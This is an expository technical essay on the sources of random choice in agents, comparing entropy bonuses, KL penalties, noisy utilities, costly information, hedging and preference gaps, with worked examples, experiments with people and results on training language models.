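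None of this shows that the agent has several utilities. The formula with one reward and an entropy bonus gives every policy the same score as the formula with many rewards and a minimum, so we could not tell from any choice between policies which formula the agent uses. The worst-case form is also too easy to obtain to be good evidence of several utilities. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any collection of rewards, some entropy-regularised problem has a solution that is optimal in the worst case over that collection. The proof takes a worst-case optimal policy and uses the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward, which is also how any policy with full support can be made soft-optimal.

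In one economic model, a desire to randomise does show that an agent has several utilities. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) studies agents who choose the best mixture of the available lotteries under a complete ranking. In the cautious version of the model, an agent with finitely many utilities strictly wants to randomise if and only if it has more than one. An agent with several utilities can't settle which is right, so it randomises to hedge between them.

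That result does not apply to soft-optimal agents. The agents in *Deliberately Stochastic* care only about the final distribution of prizes, and they always prefer a lottery that gives better chances of more money. If A pays $1 and B pays nothing, they rank A above a coin flip between A and B. A soft-optimal agent that values a dollar at 1 ranks the coin flip higher when α = 1. Its objective rewards randomness, so it would randomise even if it had no doubt about which prize is better.

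### The training objective and the trained agent

Any argument that infers the agent's preferences from its training objective, whether it concludes that they are complete or that they have gaps, must also assume that the agent has adopted the ranking used to train it. A DReST agent stores a probability for each move in each situation. It doesn't store λ, the count N or a score for any other policy, and the algorithm uses the reward only to adjust the probabilities. The complete ranking is part of the training process, and the finished agent doesn't need to represent it. The main experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the agents maximise it, since they settled near an even split even though a 68/32 split has a higher expected return over 64 mini-episodes.

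Agents that learn soft Q-values store a number for each action and use those numbers to compute the probability of choosing each action. If preferring one option to another means representing it as more rewarding, such an agent has a complete ranking of its actions in each state, and its random choices don't indicate a preference gap.

A complete objective may also hide gaps in the preferences of the people who supplied the training data. Developers of language models often ask people to choose between two answers and fit a reward to the choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person who can't compare two answers still has to pick one, and may pick differently the next time. A system that assumes complete preferences treats these inconsistent choices as errors in following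 a ranking. The fitted reward gives each answer a single number, so an agent trained on it can learn a complete ranking that the person never had.

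## What else produces Boltzmann choice, and how can the causes be told apart?

An agent can follow the Boltzmann formula exactly without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Economists have derived the same formula for agents whose tastes fluctuate and agents who must spend effort to learn what their options are worth. Either kind of agent can take A, worth 1, 73% of the time and B, worth 0, 27%, so these frequencies don't show that an agent values randomness.

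### Noisy utilities

In a *random utility model*, the agent always takes the option with the highest utility, but the utilities vary randomly from one choice to the next. Suppose the utility of action a is

U(a) = q(a) + α ε(a),

where each ε(a) is an independent draw from the *Gumbel distribution*. The chance that such a draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This agent follows the Boltzmann formula, with α as the size of the noise.

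The simplest proof turns utilities into waiting times. Let T(a) = exp(−U(a)/α), so that the highest utility has the shortest time. By the Gumbel formula, the probability that T(a) exceeds t is exp(−w(a)t), where w(a) = exp(q(a)/α). A Geiger counter that clicks w(a) times a second on average has the same distribution of waiting times. If several counters run side by side, the probability that counter a clicks first is its share of the total rate, w(a)/Σw, which is the softmax. Adding α ln π0(a) to each utility incorporates a reference policy π0.

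The first click from any counter arrives at the total rate, which gives the average of the highest utility:

E[max U(a)] = α ln Σ exp(q(a)/α) + 0.577α.

The first term is the soft value with an entropy bonus, and 0.577 is the average of a Gumbel draw. If we shift the noise so that it averages zero, the second term disappears. For A and B with α = 1, the agent's average utility is then 1.313, of which 0.731 comes from the q-values and 0.582 from noise. The 0.582 is also the entropy of the 73/27 split, so this agent gains as much by choosing whichever option the noise currently favours as the other agent gets from its entropy bonus.

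However, the agent with the entropy bonus gets a reward of 0 whenever it takes B, while the noisy agent takes B only when B has the higher utility at that moment. The noisy agent's utility averages 1.313 when it takes B, the same as when it takes A.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) credits H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak with showing in 1960 that Luce's choice model is a random utility model. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden made the version with Gumbel noise, known as conditional logit, a standard statistical method for estimating what people value from their choices.

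### Noise in a sequence of decisions

John Rust extended the model to decisions over time in 1987, in a study of Harold Zurcher, who maintained the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. He replaced engines at different mileages, although a simple cost calculation would suggest the same mileage for all of them. Rust assumed that Zurcher also weighed costs and benefits missing from the records, and modelled these as new Gumbel noise each month. If the noise averages zero, the value of a state before the agent sees that month's noise obeys the soft Bellman equations with an entropy bonus.

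In Rust's model, Zurcher maximises his utility every month. His choices look random only to an observer who can't see everything he sees.

Rust's agent also prefers states with many actions, but for a different reason. It values a state with ten equal actions α ln 10 more than a state with one because the best of ten random payoff draws tends to be higher than a single draw.

The match requires new noise at every step. An agent whose tastes drift slowly will tend to repeat its last choice when it returns to the same state. A soft-optimal agent's choices in a given state are independent. Long runs of the same choice would therefore be evidence against an entropy bonus.

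### Rewriting noise as a penalty

Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2002 that noise doesn't have to be Gumbel to have an equivalent penalty. Their result covers noise with a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Let W(q) be the average of the highest utility when the values are q. Raising q(a) slightly raises the highest utility only in the draws where a wins, so the slope of W in q(a) is the probability of choosing a. Now define a penalty on choice probabilities,

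C(p) = max over q of [Σ p(a)q(a) − W(q)].

By this definition, Σ p(a)q(a) − C(p) is at most W(q), and it equals W(q) when p is the noisy agent's choice probabilities. The noisy agent therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected value minus C. For Gumbel noise with mean zero, C is −α times the entropy of p. Normally distributed noise gives a different C.

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) conclude in *Revealing a preference for mixtures* that, in experiments, expected utility with additive errors makes the same predictions as a model in which people maximise utility minus a penalty. However, Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more options, no additive noise reproduces the choices of an agent whose penalty is −Σ ln p(a). Observing such choices would rule out additive noise, but observing softmax choices would not, because either additive noise or a penalty can produce them.

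### Costly information

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the formula in 2015 for an agent with fixed tastes and no bonus for randomness. The agent doesn't know what its options are worth. It can investigate before choosing, but more informative investigations carry a larger penalty. Economists call this *rational inattention*. The penalty is α times the *mutual information* between the true values and the choice, which measures how much the choice reveals about the values.

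Mutual information is also an average KL divergence. For each set of true values v, it takes the divergence of the agent's choice probabilities from P0, the probabilities with which the agent chooses on average over all the values it might face. The agent therefore solves the KL-penalised problem with P0 as the reference policy, and the solution is the exponential tilt

P(a|v) = P0(a) exp(v(a)/α) / Σ P0(b) exp(v(b)/α).

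In reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the reference policy, but here P0 comes from the agent's own behaviour and depends on what it expects. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and α = 1. If each is equally likely to be better, P0 gives each a probability of 0.5, and the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. If A has a 0.7 probability of being better, P0 gives A a probability of 0.93. The agent then chooses A 97% of the time when A is better and 84% of the time when B is better. If the probability that A is better exceeds 0.73, the agent always chooses A without investigating.

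An experimenter can remove this kind of randomness by telling the agent the values, so that it needs no effort to learn them. An agent with an entropy bonus already knows the values and would keep randomising.

### Randomising on purpose

Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that people may choose randomly because they want to. In his model, an agent ranks lotteries over final prizes and may prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. If nobody offers the mixture, the agent can produce it by choosing randomly between the two.

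In 2015 Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied agents who maximise

Σ p(x)u(x) − Σ c(p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of option x and c is a strictly convex cost. Setting c(p) = αp ln p gives the entropy bonus and the softmax. They also worked out which patterns of choice could come from some objective of this form. At the optimum, moving a little probability between two options that the agent sometimes chooses can't raise its score, so u(x) − c′(p(x)) is the same number for all of them. Each menu has its own such number, and an option's probability rises with its utility minus the menu's number.

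Their test, *acyclicity*, follows from this. If the agent chooses x from one menu more often than y from another, then x's utility minus the first menu's number must exceed y's utility minus the second menu's number. The data fail the test if a chain of such comparisons implies that a number exceeds itself. The simplest failure is choosing x more often than y from one menu and y more often than x from another. Softmax choices always pass if the reference policy's odds between two options don't change with the menu.

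*Regularity*, a more familiar condition, requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing another. Softmax satisfies it because a new option adds a positive term to the normalizer Z, which lowers the probability of every other option in the same proportion. Random utility models also satisfy it, since an option that has the highest utility on a menu still has the highest utility after other options are removed.

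Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their deliberate randomisers must violate regularity, unless they randomise only to break ties. For example, suppose an agent has two utility functions and judges each lottery by the lower of its two expected utilities. A scores 1 on the first utility and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. From A and C, the agent always takes C, because any chance of A lowers the second expected utility. When B is also available, an even split between A and B scores 0.5 on both utilities, which beats C. Adding B therefore raises the probability of A from 0 to a half, and regularity rules out any such increase when an option is added.

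An entropy bonus can't make two options complements in this way, because it applies to action labels and each label's contribution depends only on its own probability. The agent in the example cares about the final lottery, so the value of a chance of A depends on what else is in the mixture.

Matějka and McKay show that costly information can also cause a violation of regularity, so a violation doesn't prove that an agent is hedging. Suppose Safe pays 0.5, and Risky pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, investigating isn't worth the cost, and the agent always takes Safe. Now add a bet that loses 10 when Risky would pay 1 and wins 10 when Risky would pay 0. The agent now has good reason to investigate. It takes the bet when the bet would win and Risky when the bet would lose, so Risky's probability rises from 0 to about 1/4. The agent also fails the acyclicity test, since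 it takes Safe more often than Risky without the bet and Risky more often than Safe with it.

### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid ask when random choices could come from an agent with fixed preferences. An indifferent agent randomises among the options that tie for best. An indecisive agent, which may be unable to rank some pairs of options, randomises among those that nothing else on the menu beats. An experimenting agent can rank all the options and chooses the best one most often, but it sometimes tries others, choosing lower-ranked options less often.

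Softmax choices trivially pass the test for indifference, because they are consistent with an ordering in which every option ties. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn against taking this literally. In one of their examples, an agent picks x over y 99% of the time. This formally fits indifference, but they find it more plausible that the agent prefers x and occasionally picks y by mistake. Softmax choices also fit experimentation, and this interpretation is more informative about the agent because it recovers the order of the q-values when the reference policy is uniform.

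A menu of three options can distinguish indecisiveness from some kinds of experimentation. Suppose an agent sometimes picks z over x when offered only those two, and sometimes picks z over y when offered only those two. If the agent is indecisive, neither x nor y beats z, so it must also sometimes pick z when offered all three. But suppose the agent is an experimenter that ranks x first, y second and z last, and sometimes tries the second-best option on the menu but never anything lower. It would sometimes pick z from either pair, but never from all three, because y would then be second-best.

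Noise can reproduce the ice cream customer's pattern without an observer choosing a threshold. Suppose plain mint is worth 1, pistachio 2 and mint with chips 3, and noise raises or lowers each flavour's utility by 0.7 with equal probability. These numbers come from an example that Ok and Tserenjigmid use for another purpose. The agent takes pistachio over plain mint 75% of the time, and mint with chips over pistachio equally often. It always takes mint with chips over plain mint, because 3 − 0.7 is more than 1 + 0.7. This agent has a preference gap by Thornley's definition.

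An agent with the same three values and no noise makes exactly the same choices from every pair if it maximises expected value minus a penalty equal to the sum of its squared choice probabilities. From all three flavours, both agents take mint with chips 75% of the time, pistachio 25% of the time and plain mint never. An indecisive agent whose only firm preference is for chips over plain mint could also choose with these frequencies. But adding chips to the mint does change how the other two agents choose between it and pistachio, cutting pistachio's share from 75% to 25%.

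### Experiments with people

If people randomise on purpose, they should do so even when they know a question is a repeat. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with 80 people. They asked about ten pairs of lotteries three times each, with other questions in between. In another part, they asked the same question three times in a row and told participants it would be repeated. According to *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026), 90% of participants changed their answer at least once when the repeats were apart, and 71% did when they were consecutive. In a survey afterwards, most participants said they had varied their answers deliberately. Drifting tastes can't easily explain the 71%, since tastes would have little time to change between consecutive questions.

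Feldman and Rehbeck had 144 students use a slider to choose one of two lotteries or a mixture of them, in 79 tasks with prizes of $2, $10 and $30. Of these students, 136 chose a mixture at least once, and 44.6% of all choices were mixtures. The students then chose outright between the lotteries in two of the pairs, three times for each pair. How often a student chose a lottery correlated with its share in that student's earlier mixture, at 0.42 for one pair and 0.33 for the other. Deliberate randomisation predicts a positive correlation, but these correlations are modest, and Feldman and Rehbeck themselves call the results suggestive.

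Both behaviours could also have a common cause. People who are close to indifferent may choose inconsistently because of noise, and may also be happier to leave a decision to chance. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in three experiments in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*. In the first, they estimated each person's utility function from choices between 20 pairs of lotteries, then used it to predict inconsistency on 37 other pairs. People were less consistent when the estimated utilities were closer. They also did a task in which they could explicitly randomise at no cost. The frequencies of their repeated choices could have matched the mixtures in that task exactly, but did not.

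The second experiment offered a coin toss and halved all the prizes in some pairs, which brought the lotteries' utilities closer together. People chose the coin toss more often in those pairs. In the third experiment, some coin tosses cost money. People took these only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never did.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also re-examined Agranov and Ortoleva's data. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that differences in utility explained little beyond whether a pair was "hard" or "easy". But the hard pairs had very small differences in utility and the easy pairs had large ones, with none in between, so the labels already captured most of the effect.

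These results are evidence against the idea that inconsistent people are carrying out a mixture they would choose explicitly. They are weaker evidence against an entropy bonus, because such a bonus also makes choices less consistent when the options are closer in value.

Adeney recruited 900 people for a two-part experiment. In the first part, they mixed two lotteries with a slider or by making ten separate choices. In the second, they mixed one of the original lotteries with their own mixture. Someone who made the mixture because it was the best one available should now put all the weight on it. Someone who prefers one lottery but chooses noisily should lean towards whichever new option contains more of that lottery.

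With the slider, 14.8% of usable observations put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture, fewer than the 18.2% that random answers would produce. Noisy choice fitted 75.7%, compared with 60% to 69% for random answers, depending on how Adeney simulated them. The corresponding shares were similar for people who made ten separate choices, at 11.4% and 78.4%. But when Adeney told participants that one option was the lottery they had made or received earlier, the share that fitted a preference for mixtures rose to 23.7%, significantly above chance. Some people in the other groups may not have recognised their own mixtures.

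Adeney's test separates a preference over final lotteries from noise, but it could classify an entropy bonus as either. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0, α = 1, and a soft-optimal agent has made a 73/27 mixture of A and B. In the second part of the test, the agent chooses between A and the mixture, which is worth 0.73. If the bonus depends on the probabilities of these two new options, the agent chooses A with probability 57%, and Adeney would classify it as noisy. If the bonus depends on the overall probabilities of A and B, the agent always chooses the mixture.

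People can also report gaps in their preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's future word of the day was a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the rankings to predict each person's choice in another question and paid them according to that prediction, ignoring any "don't know" answers. Thirty-nine percent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but only in 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other.

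"Don't know" answers seem to mean something different from indifference. When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs, and to report ties between more similar ones.

Inconsistent choice was much more common than reported gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti removed the options to report a tie or a gap, participants reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated with those options available, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people weren't aware of. Noise would also explain them, so they are poor evidence for gaps unless noise is ruled out.

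### Four tests

One test is to ask the agent to commit to a probability of choosing A. An agent with an entropy bonus on that probability will set it to 0.73, whereas an agent with noisy utilities will choose 0 or 1, because a mixture can never have higher utility than the option that is currently better. Offering a coin flip as a third action is less informative. A soft-optimal agent gets no bonus for the coin's randomness, but when α = 1 it will still take the coin flip 31% of the time, just as often as it would take a sure 0.5.

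Charging for randomness separates the entropy agent from the noisy agent only if the fee applies to committing to a mixture while A and B both remain available. The entropy agent will then pay up to 0.313, the amount by which always taking A falls short of its best score, and the noisy agent will pay nothing. If the fee instead keeps B available, and the agent must otherwise take A, both agents will pay up to 0.313. The noisy agent will pay in this case because B is sometimes the better option.

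Duplicating an option tests whether the agent responds to labels or outcomes. In a well-known example from economics, commuters choose between a car and a red bus. Painting half the buses blue shouldn't persuade anyone to stop driving, but softmax with equal weights for every label predicts that it will. Similarly, giving A a second button raises A's share under an entropy bonus, and also under Gumbel noise if each button has its own noise. If the buttons share their noise, A's share stays the same. It also stays the same for Matějka and McKay's agent, whose P0 divides A's old probability between the buttons. A designer can divide the probability in a reference policy the same way.

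Sweetening an option by d raises its log-odds by d/α under both an entropy bonus and Gumbel noise. Costly information can produce a larger response. When A and B are equally likely to be the better option and α = 1, announcing that A will be worth 0.2 more whatever happens raises its log-odds by 1.01, because the agent also shifts P0 towards A. Under hedging, the log-odds may not change. The agent with two utilities splits evenly between A and B, and still does so if A improves by less than 1 on both utilities. An agent with a preference gap might respond the same way, even though the hedging agent has a complete ranking of lotteries.

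Of the causes compared in the table, a preference gap gives the least definite predictions, because an incomplete ordering determines which options the agent may take but not how often it takes each one.

| Cause | Commit to a mixture | Charge for the mixture | Duplicate an option | Sweeten an option by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Sets the softmax probabilities | Pays up to the value of the bonus | The outcome becomes more likely | Log-odds rise by d/α |
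| Independent Gumbel noise | Picks one option outright | Pays nothing | The outcome becomes more likely | Log-odds rise by d/α |
| Costly information | Picks one option outright | Pays nothing | No change | Log-odds can rise by more than d/α |
| Hedging over outcomes | Sets the best mixture | Pays if the mixture is worth more than the fee | No change | May not respond until d is large |
| Preference gap | No definite prediction | Has no reason to pay | No definite prediction | Still random after some improvements |

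## Where does the randomness of trained policies come from?

An agent that follows the Boltzmann formula exactly is an idealisation. Real policies are usually neural networks trained for a limited time, and they may never reach the probabilities that maximise their objective. They can also be random for reasons unrelated to a penalty.

### Five sources of randomness

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate text by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn more reward, often with the model from the first stage as the reference policy.

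Suppose the reference gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers that earn the same reward. The exponential tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so after rescaling they are still 0.6 and 0.4 for any α. This randomness comes from the text the model was trained to imitate. The penalty only preserves the split, since without it any split between the two answers would be optimal.

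When the rewards differ, the penalty determines how much randomness remains. If the first answer is worth 1 more than the second and α = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the first answer's odds of 1.5 to 1 by about 22,000, giving about 33,000 to 1. With α = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, and the model still gives the worse answer about 20% of the time.

Stopping training early can produce the same probabilities as a penalty. Suppose an idealised training process has no penalty, and each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.01r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. After 100 steps, the policy is the exponential tilt with α = 1, and after 1,000 steps, α = 0.1. Nobody could tell from the final policy alone whether the developers had used a penalty or stopped early.

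A fourth source is the network's output layer. It applies a softmax to finite scores, so every token has a positive probability whatever the training objective. Positive probability on every token is therefore no evidence that the objective included a penalty. For example, suppose a softmax policy chooses between A, with reward 1, and B, with reward 0. It starts from an even split and learns by gradient ascent on expected reward alone, with a learning rate of 0.1. It still chooses B about once in 2,000 choices after 10,000 steps, and about once in 20,000 after 100,000 steps.

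Finally, whoever runs the model chooses a *sampling temperature* T, which divides the scores before the softmax. If each answer is a single token, T = 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, and T = 2 turns it into 55/45. T is separate from α, although people call both "temperature". Because T divides all the log-odds, improving an answer by d raises a soft-optimal model's log-odds by d/(αT), and an observer who doesn't know T will misjudge α. Zhang (2026) adds in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that rounding and low-level code can make the software that generates text give different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical parameters.

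### The target for language models

The standard objective for the second stage treats a whole response to a prompt as one action, so the optimal policy is the reference policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this form follows from the objective, not from any particular training algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, one of the most common algorithms, as only an approximate optimiser of this objective.

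Papers disagree about whether the penalty prevents *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only a few of the many good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because the tilt gives every answer a positive probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target itself tends to concentrate probability under common settings, such as a small α and equal rewards.

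Both can be right, since an answer can have positive probability, such as one in 33,000, and still hardly ever appear. If the reference makes one correct answer 99 times as likely as another, so does the tilt. Even an answer worth 1 more than every other can stay rare. If the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, the tilt with α = 0.1 raises that to only about 2%.

### Training without a penalty

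Developers don't always include the KL penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that models trained without it typically stay close to the reference anyway, because developers rarely train them to convergence. But the models move further from the reference as training continues. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

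*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective. Suppose two answers start with equal probability and earn rewards of 1 and 0.99. In the idealised training above, the better answer's log-odds over the other grow by 0.0001 at every step without limit, so it eventually displaces the other. With a KL penalty and α = 0.1, the log-odds stop growing at 0.1, a split of 52.5% to 47.5%.

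Researchers call a rapid loss of randomness during training *entropy collapse*, but the tilt itself requires some loss. Suppose the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.5. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The reference's entropy is 1.03. The tilt with α = 0.1 almost never gives the wrong answer and splits the correct ones 60/40, so its entropy is 0.67. If the trained model's entropy falls well below 0.67, it has also lost variety among correct answers.

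A stronger KL penalty can slow the collapse. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tests this with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. In mathematics training, a KL weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

A small penalty can also cause collapse if the network can't represent the tilt, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training then favours the available policy with the highest penalised score. If α = 0.01, one extra percentage point of correct answers offsets one unit of KL divergence from the reference. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds only 0.69 units, so a policy that drops one can score higher if it is slightly more accurate.

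### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Including a KL penalty in the code doesn't guarantee that training optimises it. A language model has too many possible responses for an exact calculation, so algorithms estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. If ρ is a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy, two common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

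Both estimates average to the KL divergence. But changing the policy affects the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and how often each token appears. A program that adds the estimate to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, normally differentiates only the estimate and misses the change in frequencies.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed the gradient of the KL penalty when a model trains on its own current responses. With K1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. With K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the gradient is that of the token-level KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π). Of the four set-ups they studied, only subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient for whole responses.

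The direction of the divergence can greatly change how random the policy is. With an even reference, A worth 1, B worth 0 and α = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy takes B once in 22,000 choices. With K3 in the loss, training settles where

p + 0.05 ln p + 0.05 ln(1 − p)

is highest, with p the probability of A. The maximum is at p = 0.952, so the policy takes B about once in 21 choices. Its log-odds are 3 instead of 10. This policy is random because of a penalty, but it isn't soft-optimal.

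Shah and colleagues tested the set-ups by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with weights from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient? | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable at some weights |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
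| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

Of the two stable set-ups, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss at a weight of 0.05. Qwen's relative gains were 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology, and Llama's were 15.9% and 3.7%. These results are a good reason to use the correct gradient, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which models ended up closer to the tilt.

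*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that K3 in the loss barely regularises the model, even with a reasonable weight. In the example with A and B, it has the opposite effect and leaves far more randomness than the intended penalty would. Long responses may behave differently because the gradient of each token's estimate ignores how that token affects later ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a fix that keeps the value of K3 but takes its gradient from an estimator based on the squared log-ratio.

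*ARMOR* (2026) tracks the divergence in both directions during training. Raising the penalty weight quickly reduced KL(π‖π0), but KL(π0‖π) fell much more slowly. The second divergence is large when the model has almost stopped giving some of the reference's answers, so a small KL penalty at the end of training doesn't prove that the model has kept the reference's variety.

### References that change during training

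The soft-optimal formula assumes a fixed reference policy, but some algorithms periodically replace the reference with the current model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that if every round reaches its soft-optimal policy exactly, T rounds with penalty weight α produce the same policy as one round with weight α/T. For example, if two responses' rewards differ by 1, each round with α = 1 multiplies the odds of the better one by e. Ten such rounds multiply them by about 22,000, as does one round with α = 0.1.

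After enough rounds, the penalty leaves almost no randomness except the inherited split between equally good answers. Readers therefore can't learn much about the final policy from a published value of α unless the developers also report how often they replaced the reference. Developers have a strong incentive to replace it, since in Zhang and Zhang's tests on five mathematics benchmarks, their method averaged 46.58 with a changing reference and 32.96 with a fixed one.

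### Measuring the distance from the tilt

A model's penalised score falls short of the best possible score by α times the model's KL divergence from the tilt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this regret identity for language models. To calculate the shortfall, a developer needs the best possible score as well as the model's own. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that the best possible score is α times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/α) over the reference's responses, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from the reference.

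Suppose the reference gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 to two correct answers and 0.5 to a wrong one. With α = 0.1, the best possible score is 0.931. If the trained model gives the same three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, its accuracy is 0.8 and its divergence from the reference is 0.34, so it scores 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.766. This is 0.165 below the best score, and dividing that shortfall by α gives the model's divergence from the tilt, 1.65.

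Giving the wrong answer too often accounts for 1.50 of this divergence, and splitting the correct answers 7 to 1 instead of 3 to 2 accounts for the other 0.15. Tan and Hong's theory covers only the first part. It assumes idealised training that preserves the reference's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, so the divergence depends only on the current and target accuracies.

Papers on training language models usually report accuracy and sometimes divergence from the reference, but seldom this distance from the tilt. Zhang and Zhang's training loss could be used to measure it, because the loss equals the shortfall when a model trains on its own current responses. But an estimate from a small group of responses is too low on average, and estimates of the best possible score can miss correct answers that the reference rarely produces.

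Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared trained policies with the tilt less directly. In their toy problem with 100 actions, two separate regions had equal reward and the rest had none. GRPO covered both regions at every positive KL weight they tried, as the tilt would. *Self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the training, collapsed onto one region.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. Even with a KL penalty, the model trained with GRPO found relatively few kinds of route, and adding a reward for variety increased the number. A penalty that preserves variety in a toy problem may therefore preserve less of it in a language model, although some routes in the training graphs were also shorter and easier, which may explain part of the result.

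### When entropy changes the best behaviour

In control tasks, an entropy bonus can change which behaviour is best as well as how random it is. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In either state, the agent chooses again from the same range. In the good state, it earns 1 for a number within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 for any other. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it chooses.

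The agent maximises reward by going to the good state and choosing a number near zero. But with an entropy bonus and α = 1, the soft value of the good state is about −0.62, because the agent must keep to a tenth of the range there. The soft value of the bad state is about −0.30, because the agent can spread its choices over the whole range. Under the soft-optimal policy, the agent therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time.

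Lowering α below about 0.86 makes the good state more valuable again. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference would not help. It removes the advantage of having more actions available, but both states offer the same range of actions, and the disadvantage of having to act precisely would remain.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions. They can make the entropy-maximising agent follow any policy they like at a chosen state by inserting extra states after it, without changing the policy that maximises reward. The proof doesn't show how common such states are in practice, so they also ran experiments.

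One study compared soft actor-critic, which uses an entropy bonus, with PPO, its example of an algorithm that doesn't maximise entropy. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop, where the bonus helped it explore. On the quadrotor, soft actor-critic learned quickly with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics.

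These algorithms differ in more than entropy, so the comparison alone can't show what caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues changed soft actor-critic to learn both soft and ordinary Q-values, and to use the ordinary ones wherever the two differed greatly. The new version steered and braked to bring the vehicle back to its path, and lifted the quadrotor towards its track. This is much better evidence that the entropy bonus caused the failures.

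### Tests of language models' preferences

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models on choices between financial portfolios, using the scores the models give each option. Most models showed near-perfect completeness. This is only weak evidence against preference gaps in Thornley's sense, because a model can lean consistently towards one option and still choose at random before and after an improvement to the other.

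The models did worst on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change the comparison between the first two. A soft-optimal policy satisfies this condition in a single choice if the reference odds stay fixed. The failures suggest that one fixed weight per option doesn't describe these models, perhaps because mentioning a new option in the prompt changes how likely they are to choose the others.

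*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks reasoning models to choose between two options in areas including economics and ethics. It counts completeness as violated if a model calls the options incomparable or changes its choice when the researchers swap the options' order. A single completeness score combines the first kind of response, which could report a preference gap, with the second, which could come from a habit of picking whichever option appears first.

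*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and OSS-120B incomplete rankings and asks questions that the rankings may not settle. It measures how often the models give a definite answer when the rankings don't imply one. This tests reasoning about preferences supplied in the prompt, so a model with complete preferences of its own could still get a perfect score.

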